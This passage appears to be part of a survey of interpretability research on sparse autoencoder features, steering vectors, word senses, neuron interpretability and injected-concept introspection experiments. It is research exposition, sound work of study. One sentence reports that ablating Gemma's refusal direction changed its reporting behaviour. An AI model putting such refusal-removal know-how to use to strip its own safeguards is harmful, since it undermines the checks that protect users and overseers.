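Even if an SAE has a feature for a rare concept, another SAE trained the same way may not, because training starts from random numbers and different starting numbers can lead to different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

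Common features recur more reliably across SAE training runs. Song and colleagues trained several SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and paired each feature in one run with its closest match in another. They scored each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Times active per million tokens | Feature pairs | Average similarity |
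|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The similarity of the rarest features varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some recurred almost exactly. More similar pairs were also closer in meaning. When a language model compared the written descriptions of paired features on a scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for the most similar.

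Some features that fail to recur stand for concepts that aren't rare. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, a much smaller difference than the range in the table above.

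Unstable features often tracked pieces of words, punctuation or capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

When a feature fails to recur, the information it captured may still be present. Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability comes from these different divisions rather than from noise. A concept with its own feature in one SAE may be spread over several features in another.

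Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more data makes their features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if the direction used to detect it and the direction used to rebuild activations both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same feature in the 500-million-token version. For one common type of SAE, the share of features that met this test rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

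Accuracy at detecting a concept with a single feature changed much less. In two SAEs of an older type, it rose from 0.756 to 0.805 and from 0.791 to 0.808 when the training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. A researcher who only needs some feature that detects a concept can therefore use far less data than one who needs the same feature to appear again. These scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't show how well the smaller runs did on rare concepts.

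### Why frequency may not predict steering

*What MoE Routing Controls* tested nine concepts and found no tendency for more common ones to be easier to steer. Such a tendency should appear if frequency made concepts easier to work with in general. To steer Qwen3-30B-A3B towards religion, the researchers ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and noted which expert the router ranked highest at each layer. Then, while the model wrote, they raised the router's scores for the experts that had most often ranked highest. For comparison, they gave the same boost to experts picked at random.

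In one test, the experts were chosen using Chinese words and the effect was measured on English words, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the words it was given. English words about religion became 7.1 times as probable as they were with random experts, and words about money became 3.6 times as probable. Steering was unreliable for six of the nine concepts (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time).

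The researchers found almost no correlation between word frequency and the strength of the steering effect (r = 0.11). They had considered whether concepts with rarer words might be easier to steer, but religion, which steered best, was more probable than most of the other concepts even before steering.

This is weak evidence that frequency is irrelevant. With only nine concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible. All nine are also everyday topics, so the comparison doesn't test concepts as rare as the ones that SAEs miss. The steering was also slight, raising the probability of religion words from about 0.1% to 0.8% and hardly changing the text that the model wrote.

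Frequency probably still matters less for steering, because a researcher who computes a difference of means chooses the examples, while an SAE has to learn a concept from whatever text it is trained on. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text can appear in half of the examples used to build a steering vector. The AXBENCH comparison used only 144 labelled examples per concept, which researchers can collect even for an obscure subject.

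A steering vector's effect depends on what the model does with it. Billa found that steering worked best for concepts whose directions lined up with the matrix that produces the model's output. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering also works better when the differences between paired examples all point in a similar direction. A concept's frequency in training text might influence both properties, but a common word can lack either one.

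However, the causality score that Merullo and colleagues used is itself a test of steering, because it measures whether editing an activation changes the model's answer, and that score rose strongly with frequency. The two results are compatible if frequency matters mainly up to a threshold. Stars and constellations appeared together too rarely for the edits to work well, while relations above the threshold already scored close to the maximum. Religion, food and travel may all be so common that differences in frequency no longer matter. Testing this would require steering rare and common concepts of the same kind with the same method.

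Whether a gap in an SAE's dictionary prevents steering also depends on the method. If a London borough has no feature of its own, a researcher can't steer toward it by amplifying SAE features. With a hundred passages about the borough, the researcher could still compute a difference of means, because the model itself has learned about the borough.

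## Words with several meanings and concepts with many subtypes

Many names refer to more than one thing, so counting how often a name appears in training text may not measure how often a particular concept does. "Lead" has two unrelated meanings, and "San Francisco" covers a city's bridges, weather, politics and sports teams. A researcher who looks for either with a single direction or feature may find only part of the concept, or a mixture of several.

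Polysemy, where a word such as "lead" has more than one meaning, is different from polysemanticity, where a single neuron in a model or feature in an SAE responds to several unrelated concepts. Either can occur without the other. A model could have a separate, clean direction for each meaning of "lead", and a polysemantic neuron could respond to both zinc and tennis, although neither word is ambiguous.

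### Several senses in one word vector

Older language programs gave each word one vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) asked what that vector contains for a word like "tie", which can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They took pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single artificial word, and trained a vector for it. Each new vector lay close to the plane containing the two original words' vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97 between the vector and the plane.

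The vector for an ambiguous word is therefore close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. Arora and colleagues derive the weights from a mathematical model of how text is produced. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

v ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] v₂

If "tie" means clothing in 90% of its uses and a drawn match in 10%, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Experiments with merged words, reported in an early version of the paper, gave rare senses more weight than this. The common word kept a weight of about 1, while the weight of the rare one fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. At a ratio of nine to one, that trend gives the rare sense a weight of about 0.5.

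Knowing that the vector is a sum isn't enough to find its parts, because infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same sum. Arora and colleagues addressed this by analysing about 60,000 words together. They searched for roughly 2,000 shared directions such that each word's vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. "Tie" shares one direction with "trousers" and "blouse", another with "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third with "wires" and "cables".

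The method can recover a rare sense of a word because other words share the direction for that sense. The clothing direction comes mostly from words like "blouse" and "skirt", so the method can find it even if "tie" seldom means clothing. The weight "tie" places on that direction only has to be large enough to stand out from noise. Very small weights are not, so allowing more than five directions per word brought in many that matched no real sense. Even with five, one of the directions for "tie" was a mistake, linking it to "operatic" and "soprano".

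In a test on 200 ambiguous words, the method picked four senses for each word from a list of 20. About 65% of its choices were correct, and they covered 75% of the true senses, similar to the results of non-native English speakers. An SAE applies much the same idea to a language model's activations.

### How context separates the senses

A modern language model also starts with one vector per token, but its layers then change that vector. The word "space" has the same starting list h₀ in a sentence about astronauts as in one about a gap between someone's teeth, apart from information about the word's position. The layers then add different updates because of attention, the only part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. If "astronauts" comes earlier in the sentence, attention can add information about it to the activation for "space".

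These models process text from left to right, so only earlier words can help determine which sense of a word is meant. In "The space between his teeth", only "The" comes before "space", so nothing yet rules out outer space. To study how the model represents the intended sense, a researcher has to use an activation from later in the text.

### Whether SAE features follow word senses

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs have different features for different senses of a word. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They put each sentence into a fixed template and found the feature with the highest value on the shared word.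 The top feature should be the same for both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't.

Most of the SAEs were trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Sometimes they separated a word's meanings as hoped. After the sentence about astronauts, the top feature for "space" promoted words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". After the sentence about teeth, a different top feature promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

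It worked much less well on average. Minegishi and colleagues also tested publicly available SAEs for three models:

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top feature when the meanings match | 94% | 72% | 74% |
| Different top features when the meanings differ | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 66% | 51% | 52% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the top feature changed almost as often when the word had the same meaning in both halves of a pair (26% of pairs) as when it had different meanings (30%).

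These figures may understate what the SAEs capture, because the test compares only the strongest feature in each sentence. If a feature for the word "space" in any sense is strongest in both sentences, the pair counts as a failure, even when weaker features distinguish outer space from a gap. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing all the active features in future.

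They also compared three kinds of SAE. A standard ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE removes every value below a threshold. Researchers developed the TopK and JumpReLU versions to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features.

The comparison used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning. The standard SAE scored 0.762, the better of two JumpReLU SAEs 0.667, and the best TopK SAE 0.655. An SAE whose top feature never changed with the meaning would also score 0.667, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The better JumpReLU SAE behaved almost exactly this way, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500.

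Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily give features that follow word senses. That conclusion is sound, since the training objective doesn't measure meaning. Their ranking of the three SAE types is less certain. The standard SAE had 531 active features on average for activations of only 768 numbers, and the JumpReLU ones had more than 700, while the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had fewer than 300 active features out of millions. The ranking could be different for SAEs as sparse as those researchers normally use.

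Enlarging the dictionary from about 6,000 features to about 49,000 raised accuracy at layer 4 from 60% to 67%, but doubling it again brought no further gain.

Minegishi and colleagues also report that deeper layers separate senses better, starting at about layer 6, and that SAEs trained on the output of attention separate them better than those trained on other parts of the same layer. Both findings are based on how often the top feature differed when the meanings differed. As the researchers point out, an SAE with random features would get a nearly perfect score on that measure, because its top feature would almost never be the same twice. The attention SAE had a lower F1 than the others, so its features may simply have been less consistent. The model's architecture is better evidence that attention matters, because attention is the only way context can reach a word.

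### Mixed senses in probes and steering vectors

With a probe or a difference of means, a careless choice of examples mixes the senses in the same way that old word vectors did. Suppose a share p of the positive examples for "lead" are about the metal and the rest are about leading a team. The difference of means is then

v = p · v_metal + (1 − p) · v_team

where each vector on the right is what the researcher would have got from that sense alone.

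Let v_metal be (2, 0) and v_team be (0, 2), measured from an average of (0, 0) for texts without the word. If 80% of the examples are about the metal and the rest are about leading a team, v is (1.6, 0.4). Adding v to an activation pushes the model mostly towards metal and slightly towards leadership. Used as a detector, v gives a typical text about the metal a score of 3.2 and a typical text about leading a team a score of 0.8. The average positive example scores 2.72, so a threshold halfway between that and zero would be 1.36, and the detector would miss a typical text about leading a team.

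A trained linear probe has an advantage here because its weights don't have to come from the averages. Weights of (1, 1) would give both kinds of text a score of 2, which is useful for finding every use of the word. A probe meant to find only the metal should be trained with sentences about leadership among the negative examples.

The harder negatives in AXBENCH, which used a related word in another sense, come close to this test. Linear probes had a high average score there, which suggests that they can handle such examples, although the average also includes easier negatives. For steering, the arithmetic implies that a vector built from examples of several senses will give a blurred push, but not how much the blurring affects the text. Measuring that effect would require steering the same model with vectors built from one sense and from several.

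### One concept divided among many features

A name with only one meaning can still correspond to many features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It fits the SAE's training objective, because texts about different aspects of the city have different activations, and narrower features can reconstruct each of them more closely.

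Splitting makes the broad concept harder to find. With the smallest SAE, a researcher could detect San Francisco with one feature. With the largest, any one of the eleven features might miss most mentions of the city, so the researcher has to find all of them and treat the concept as present when at least one is active.

Researchers can measure splitting with a task where the right answer is known, such as identifying a word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers use a small probe to find the feature that best predicts a given letter, then add a second feature. If the second raises F1 by more than 0.03, the concept counts as split. For example, one feature might cover words beginning with a capital S and another might cover words beginning with a lowercase s.

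### General features with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a less visible problem in the same first-letter task, which they call feature absorption. A feature that seemed to stand for a first letter failed to activate on some words that began with that letter. On those words, a more specific feature carried the information about the letter instead.

The sparsity penalty gives an SAE a reason to do this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1: s, for "begins with S", and w, for everything particular to the word "short". An SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

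- With two features, one for s and one for w, each with a value of 1. The penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.
- With one feature whose direction is (s + w)/√2 and whose value is √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but using one feature gives a lower training loss. If "short" is common enough to have its own feature, training therefore tends to put the S direction into that feature and keep the general S feature off whenever "short" appears. The general feature still activates on S words that have no feature of their own.

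Suppose a text has 100 words beginning with S, and specific features have absorbed 30 of them. The general feature for words beginning with S is active only on the other 70, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 70%. A researcher who names features by reading the texts that activate them most strongly would see only words beginning with S, and no sign that 30 are missing.

A word or subtype needs to be fairly common to get its own feature, so a general feature can miss familiar cases and still detect obscure ones. An SAE feature for fraud, for example, might miss a well-known type of fraud. Switching off the general feature to remove a concept would miss the same cases, because an absorbing feature can carry the information that affects the model's output, as Chanin and colleagues found for first-letter information.

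A linear probe doesn't have this problem because it is trained on the activation itself. In the example, the activation for "short" contains the S direction whichever features the SAE uses, so the probe can still detect it. Chanin and colleagues compared probes with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The SAEs varied widely in precision and recall, and none matched the probe. The cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 100 active features per token. Tuning such settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

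Matryoshka SAEs divide their dictionary into nested parts and train the smaller parts to reconstruct the activation without the rest. A small part has no room for a feature for "short", so it has to use its general S feature on that word. This should weaken the incentive for absorption between broad and narrow features. The incentive remains when both features are in the smallest part, because training still favors one active feature over two.

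### Whether larger dictionaries bring general features back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that general features that seem to disappear through splitting and absorption as an SAE grows can return in a larger one. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few basic features, and prove that under certain conditions larger SAEs recover more and more of these, starting with the most common. A large enough SAE should then have features for both a broad concept and its subtypes.

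An SAE's dictionary can be compared to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save effort by inventing one word for the combination. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "pavement". An efficient vocabulary should therefore include words for the parts if they also occur separately.

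Peng and colleagues tested the theory on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. They also examined hierarchies of word beginnings, geography and species. At every level of each hierarchy, one of the two largest SAE sizes recovered the concepts best. The match for some broad concepts got worse as the SAEs grew and then improved again.

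These experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and don't generate new text. The result may not carry over to activations in models like Claude, where the feature for San Francisco was still splitting into more specific ones at 34 million features. The theory also requires setting the right number of active features per text, which a researcher doesn't know in advance.

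Evidence from image models points the other way. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was striped. They then checked whether the features matched to that attribute turned on or off as expected. Features in larger dictionaries matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. A feature can match a concept across a dataset by tracking something that usually accompanies the concept, and only the paired images would expose this.

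### How many features a concept needs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when a single feature can pick out a concept exactly. They define a concept as a set of examples. In a standard SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one feature can match a concept exactly only if some flat boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else.

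A detector that requires several features to be active at once can isolate some concepts that a single feature can't. If activations consisted of just two numbers, for example, one straight line couldn't isolate a cluster surrounded by other points, but four lines could form a box around it. The method still fails if other points lie among the cluster's examples, because any region formed this way that contains the examples also contains everything between them. This is a particular difficulty for subtypes, since this method can't separate a subtype from the rest of a broader concept if the rest lies among the subtype's examples, however many features the SAE has.

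Combining features also lets a dictionary represent more concepts than it has features. With 100 features and at most two per concept, there are 100 single features and 4,950 pairs, so the dictionary can represent up to 5,050 concepts. These results show what is possible, but not that training will find the necessary features.

Requiring several features to be active at once makes a detector narrower, which helps when each feature alone responds to too much. A split concept like San Francisco needs a broader detector that is active when any of the concept's features is active. Klotz and colleagues developed a method for building one. Suppose a concept appears in ten images. Feature A is active on six of them, B on five of those six, and C on the other four, and none is active on images without the concept. Choosing the two features with the best individual scores would give A and B, which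 cover only six images. The method instead starts with A, sets aside the images it covers, and adds the feature that best matches the rest. That feature is C, and the pair covers all ten images.

Groups chosen this way consistently matched human labels better than single features. A study that looks for only one feature per concept can therefore make a concept seem poorly represented even when all its parts are in the dictionary. But the method needs labelled examples, which removes one of the advantages of an SAE.

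### Whether single neurons are cleaner than researchers thought

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. Besides attention, each layer contains a network of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron resembles an SAE feature but is part of the model itself.

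*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, found in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the architecture of one early image model and weak tools for studying it. Improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

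Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in these models have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though they may also have others. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, describes a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally involved with tornadoes instead.

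Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

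Other work supports the narrower claim that a model uses relatively few neurons at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Most neurons could still have one job, but someone explaining a large model's output has more of them to interpret.

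If neurons are usable units, researchers can avoid the problems of training a dictionary, including absorption caused by its sparsity penalty. They would still have to handle concepts spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The "John" neuron illustrates why a unit might be better for steering than for detection. Amplifying it should make "John" more likely in any context, but its activity alone doesn't show whether the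 text is about the Gospel or the password cracker.

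## Concrete and abstract concepts

People recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones and remember them better, according to studies cited in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025). Tests on single words give mixed support to the idea that language models have a similar bias, with a clearer direction for "gold" than for "justice". Tests on whole behaviours seem to contradict it, because concrete formatting rules, such as giving exactly three bullet points, are harder to steer than tones and personas.

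### How researchers measure concreteness

Most studies in English use concreteness ratings that Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published in 2014. More than 4,000 people rated about 40,000 words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) reports that nouns in this collection average 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49. A researcher who compares concrete and abstract words from mixed parts of speech is therefore partly comparing nouns with adjectives.

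Concreteness ratings apply to words on their own, but a sentence can change how concrete a word is. For example, "window" refers to something people can touch in "the window in the wall" but not in "a window of opportunity". A study that labels every use of "window" as concrete will therefore mix concrete and abstract uses.

### Whether models represent concreteness

Iaia and colleagues tested whether concreteness organises the word vectors of language models as it organises people's judgments. They showed 40 German nouns to 40 people in sets of three, such as the words for body, face and figure. For each set, the participant picked the word least like the other two, and the researchers counted the remaining pair as similar. Together, the participants judged all 9,880 possible sets, which gave a similarity score for every pair of words.

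The researchers compared these scores with the distances between the same words in five models. The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector, and 0.14 for GPT-2. When they removed from the word vectors whatever a linear formula could predict from concreteness, the match with people's judgments fell substantially. Word frequency, word length and similarity of spelling didn't explain the match in the same way.

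The researchers deliberately picked related nouns that varied widely in concreteness, which favoured this result. They also used each model's starting vectors, before any layer had changed them. GPT-2, the model most like today's chat models, showed no significant link to concreteness.

Ghosh and Jiang studied activations in larger and newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model a sentence from Wikipedia and asked it to rate the concreteness of one noun in that sentence from 1 to 5. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the words that reveal a noun's meaning may come after the noun. Then they trained a small network to predict the human rating from that activation.

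| | With the sentence | Noun alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's written rating with the human one | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Correlation of the rating predicted from the activation | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 |

The activations contained more information about concreteness than the models' answers did. The 0.98 result may be partly due to repetition, because the collection could include several sentences about the same noun. If a noun appeared in both the training and test sets, the network could have memorised its rating.

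With the sentence included, the correlation was highest in the early layers and then declined. This is expected if later layers represent how the sentence uses the noun, since the human rating doesn't depend on the sentence. To check, Ghosh and Jiang compared 500 pairs of sentences containing the same noun, used literally in one and figuratively in the other. From about the second layer on, the predicted concreteness was higher for the literal sentences.

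They also computed the difference between the mean activations for nouns rated 4 or higher for concreteness and nouns rated 2 or lower. In the middle and late layers, concreteness lay mostly along a single direction. An activation's position along it identified figurative language about as well as a classifier that used the whole activation. Adding the direction while the model rewrote a text made the result more literal or more figurative, depending on the sign.

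Researchers can therefore both locate and steer concreteness, but that doesn't make concrete concepts easier to find than abstract ones. The concreteness direction can also get into other steering vectors. If a researcher builds a vector for "garlic" by taking its activation and subtracting the average activation for a mixture of words, the vector will also push towards concreteness, while one built the same way for "skepticism" will also push towards abstraction.

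### Asking a model to name an injected concept

Some experiments compare individual words by adding a concept's vector to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detects anything. Lindsey (2026) developed this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

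Lindsey got a vector for "justice" by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about justice" and subtracting the average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

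Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", although it had some success with every category Lindsey tried. The concreteness effect would predict the opposite. But Lindsey compared the categories at a single strength, and the best strength varied between concepts, so the abstract vectors may have been closer to their best strength.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a different pattern in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They tested 500 concepts 100 times each. On average, the model reported an injection in 38.2% of trials, but the rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts and zero for 63.

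The concepts the model reported most reliably tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. It never reported some abstract concepts, such as irony, karma and skepticism, but it also never reported some concrete ones, such as pillows, silk and mirrors. Macar and colleagues describe the concrete concepts it missed as more generic. Being concrete may help this model report a concept, but it clearly isn't enough.

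Macar and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for concepts the model rarely reported from the average for those it often reported. Prompts about concrete objects scored high along the resulting direction, and prompts about abstract concepts scored low. But prompts about coding and science scored almost as high, and the lowest scores came from text in which a speaker corrects a mistake. The researchers think the direction separates factual content from uncertainty, a distinction that overlaps with concreteness but isn't the same.

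To test whether the direction affects how often the model reports a concept, the researchers took the vectors of concepts that the model usually reported and changed their position along the direction to match that of a concept it usually missed. The report rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. The reverse change raised the rate for usually missed concepts from 8.8% to 34.2%. Replacing everything in the vectors except that position had effects of similar size (a fall to 44.4% and a rise to 32.8%), so much of the difference between concepts lies outside this direction.

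A third experiment suggests that abstract concepts are easier for a model to identify, though it tested only nine concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the model, since the signal was weaker in the final output. The model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%. It never identified cats or bread, the two most concrete items on the list.

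Those figures come from the prompt that revealed the most about the injected concept, out of 24 the researchers tried. The model was also trained specifically to write code, which may explain its success with programming. With so few concepts tested, the failures on cats and bread could have a cause other than concreteness.

### What models guess when they are wrong

Models often report that a concept was injected but name the wrong one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) studied these errors with 821 nouns and two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

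Even excluding guesses of "apple", the models' wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts. Qwen's had an average concreteness of 4.06, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts. Llama's were more concrete by 0.28, and also more common and more pleasant. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is, so they guess a typical noun.

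This habit could make concrete concepts look easier to name than they are. If a model says "apple" whenever it is unsure, it will be right when the injected concept is an apple. The same guess might also pass for "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", which are among the 821 nouns, because the judge in this study was told to accept closely related answers. A fair comparison of concrete and abstract words would need to subtract correct default guesses.

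It would also need to account for frequency, because models are more likely to guess common words by default, whether or not those words have better vectors. Qwen's and Llama's wrong answers tend to be concrete, common words, but these errors don't show which injected words the models named correctly. Lindsey's abstract nouns are hard to explain as default guesses of this kind, although Opus 4.1's default guesses may be different.

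### Why naming is an indirect test of steering

A vector can steer a model well even if the model can't name the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested their vectors by steering with them before the experiment. The cat vector made the model talk about cats, but the model never chose cats when asked to pick the injected concept from a list. Judged by the naming test alone, the vector would seem to have failed to capture the concept.

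The same thing can happen within a single reply. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Macar and colleagues found something similar with "irony", which Gemma never reported. In one reply, Gemma denied the injection but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. Both vectors influenced the text, so these replies would count as at least partial successes in a test of steering.

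Naming an injected concept can also depend on ordinary steering. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected the vector at a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. At one layer, correct guesses came after about 43 words and wrong ones after about 12, possibly because the vector pulls the text towards its concept gradually.

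A concept's detection score also depends on how readily the model reports an injection. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, and at a low steering strength the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms rose less, from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both reported an injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to answer "no" as well as a weak vector.

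Some reports may not involve detection. At many layers, Qwen and Llama were about as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one in themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore limited some of their later tests to layers with a clear gap between the two rates.

These experiments don't establish that either concrete or abstract words are easier. The best results came from abstract nouns in Claude and mostly from concrete ones in Gemma, and the test depends on too many things besides the quality of the vector. Steering towards both kinds of word and judging the resulting text would provide direct evidence.

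### From formatting rules to personas

Research on behaviours does measure steering directly, but it uses a different scale. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* introduces ASTEER, a collection of about 1.4 million steered outputs for 150 target concepts. The researchers divided the concepts into three levels of 50 each:

- **Low:** surface form, such as using emojis, writing in capitals or giving exactly three bullet points.
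- **Mid:** features of tone and argument, such as sarcasm, a formal style, an explicit warning or the use of analogies.
- **High:** personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering like a lawyer, mentioning music or weighing pros and cons.

They built each vector from 50 texts that showed the concept and 50 that didn't, then steered answers to the same 50 everyday prompts. A language model judged whether each answer lacked the concept, no longer made sense as a reply, or succeeded, meaning that it showed the concept and still addressed the prompt. The researchers excluded prompt-concept pairs that succeeded without steering.

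| Model | Vector | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Linear probe | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear probe | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear probe | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

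In every row, low-level concepts had roughly half the success rate of the others, and mid-level concepts did slightly better than high-level ones. The researchers suggest that linear steering vectors capture surface properties of text less well than richer, more abstract ones.

The percentages appear to include every steering strength tested, from too weak to too strong. There were 45 strengths for difference of means and 18 for probes. Multiplying these 63 strengths by 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models gives 1,417,500 outputs, which matches the size of the collection.

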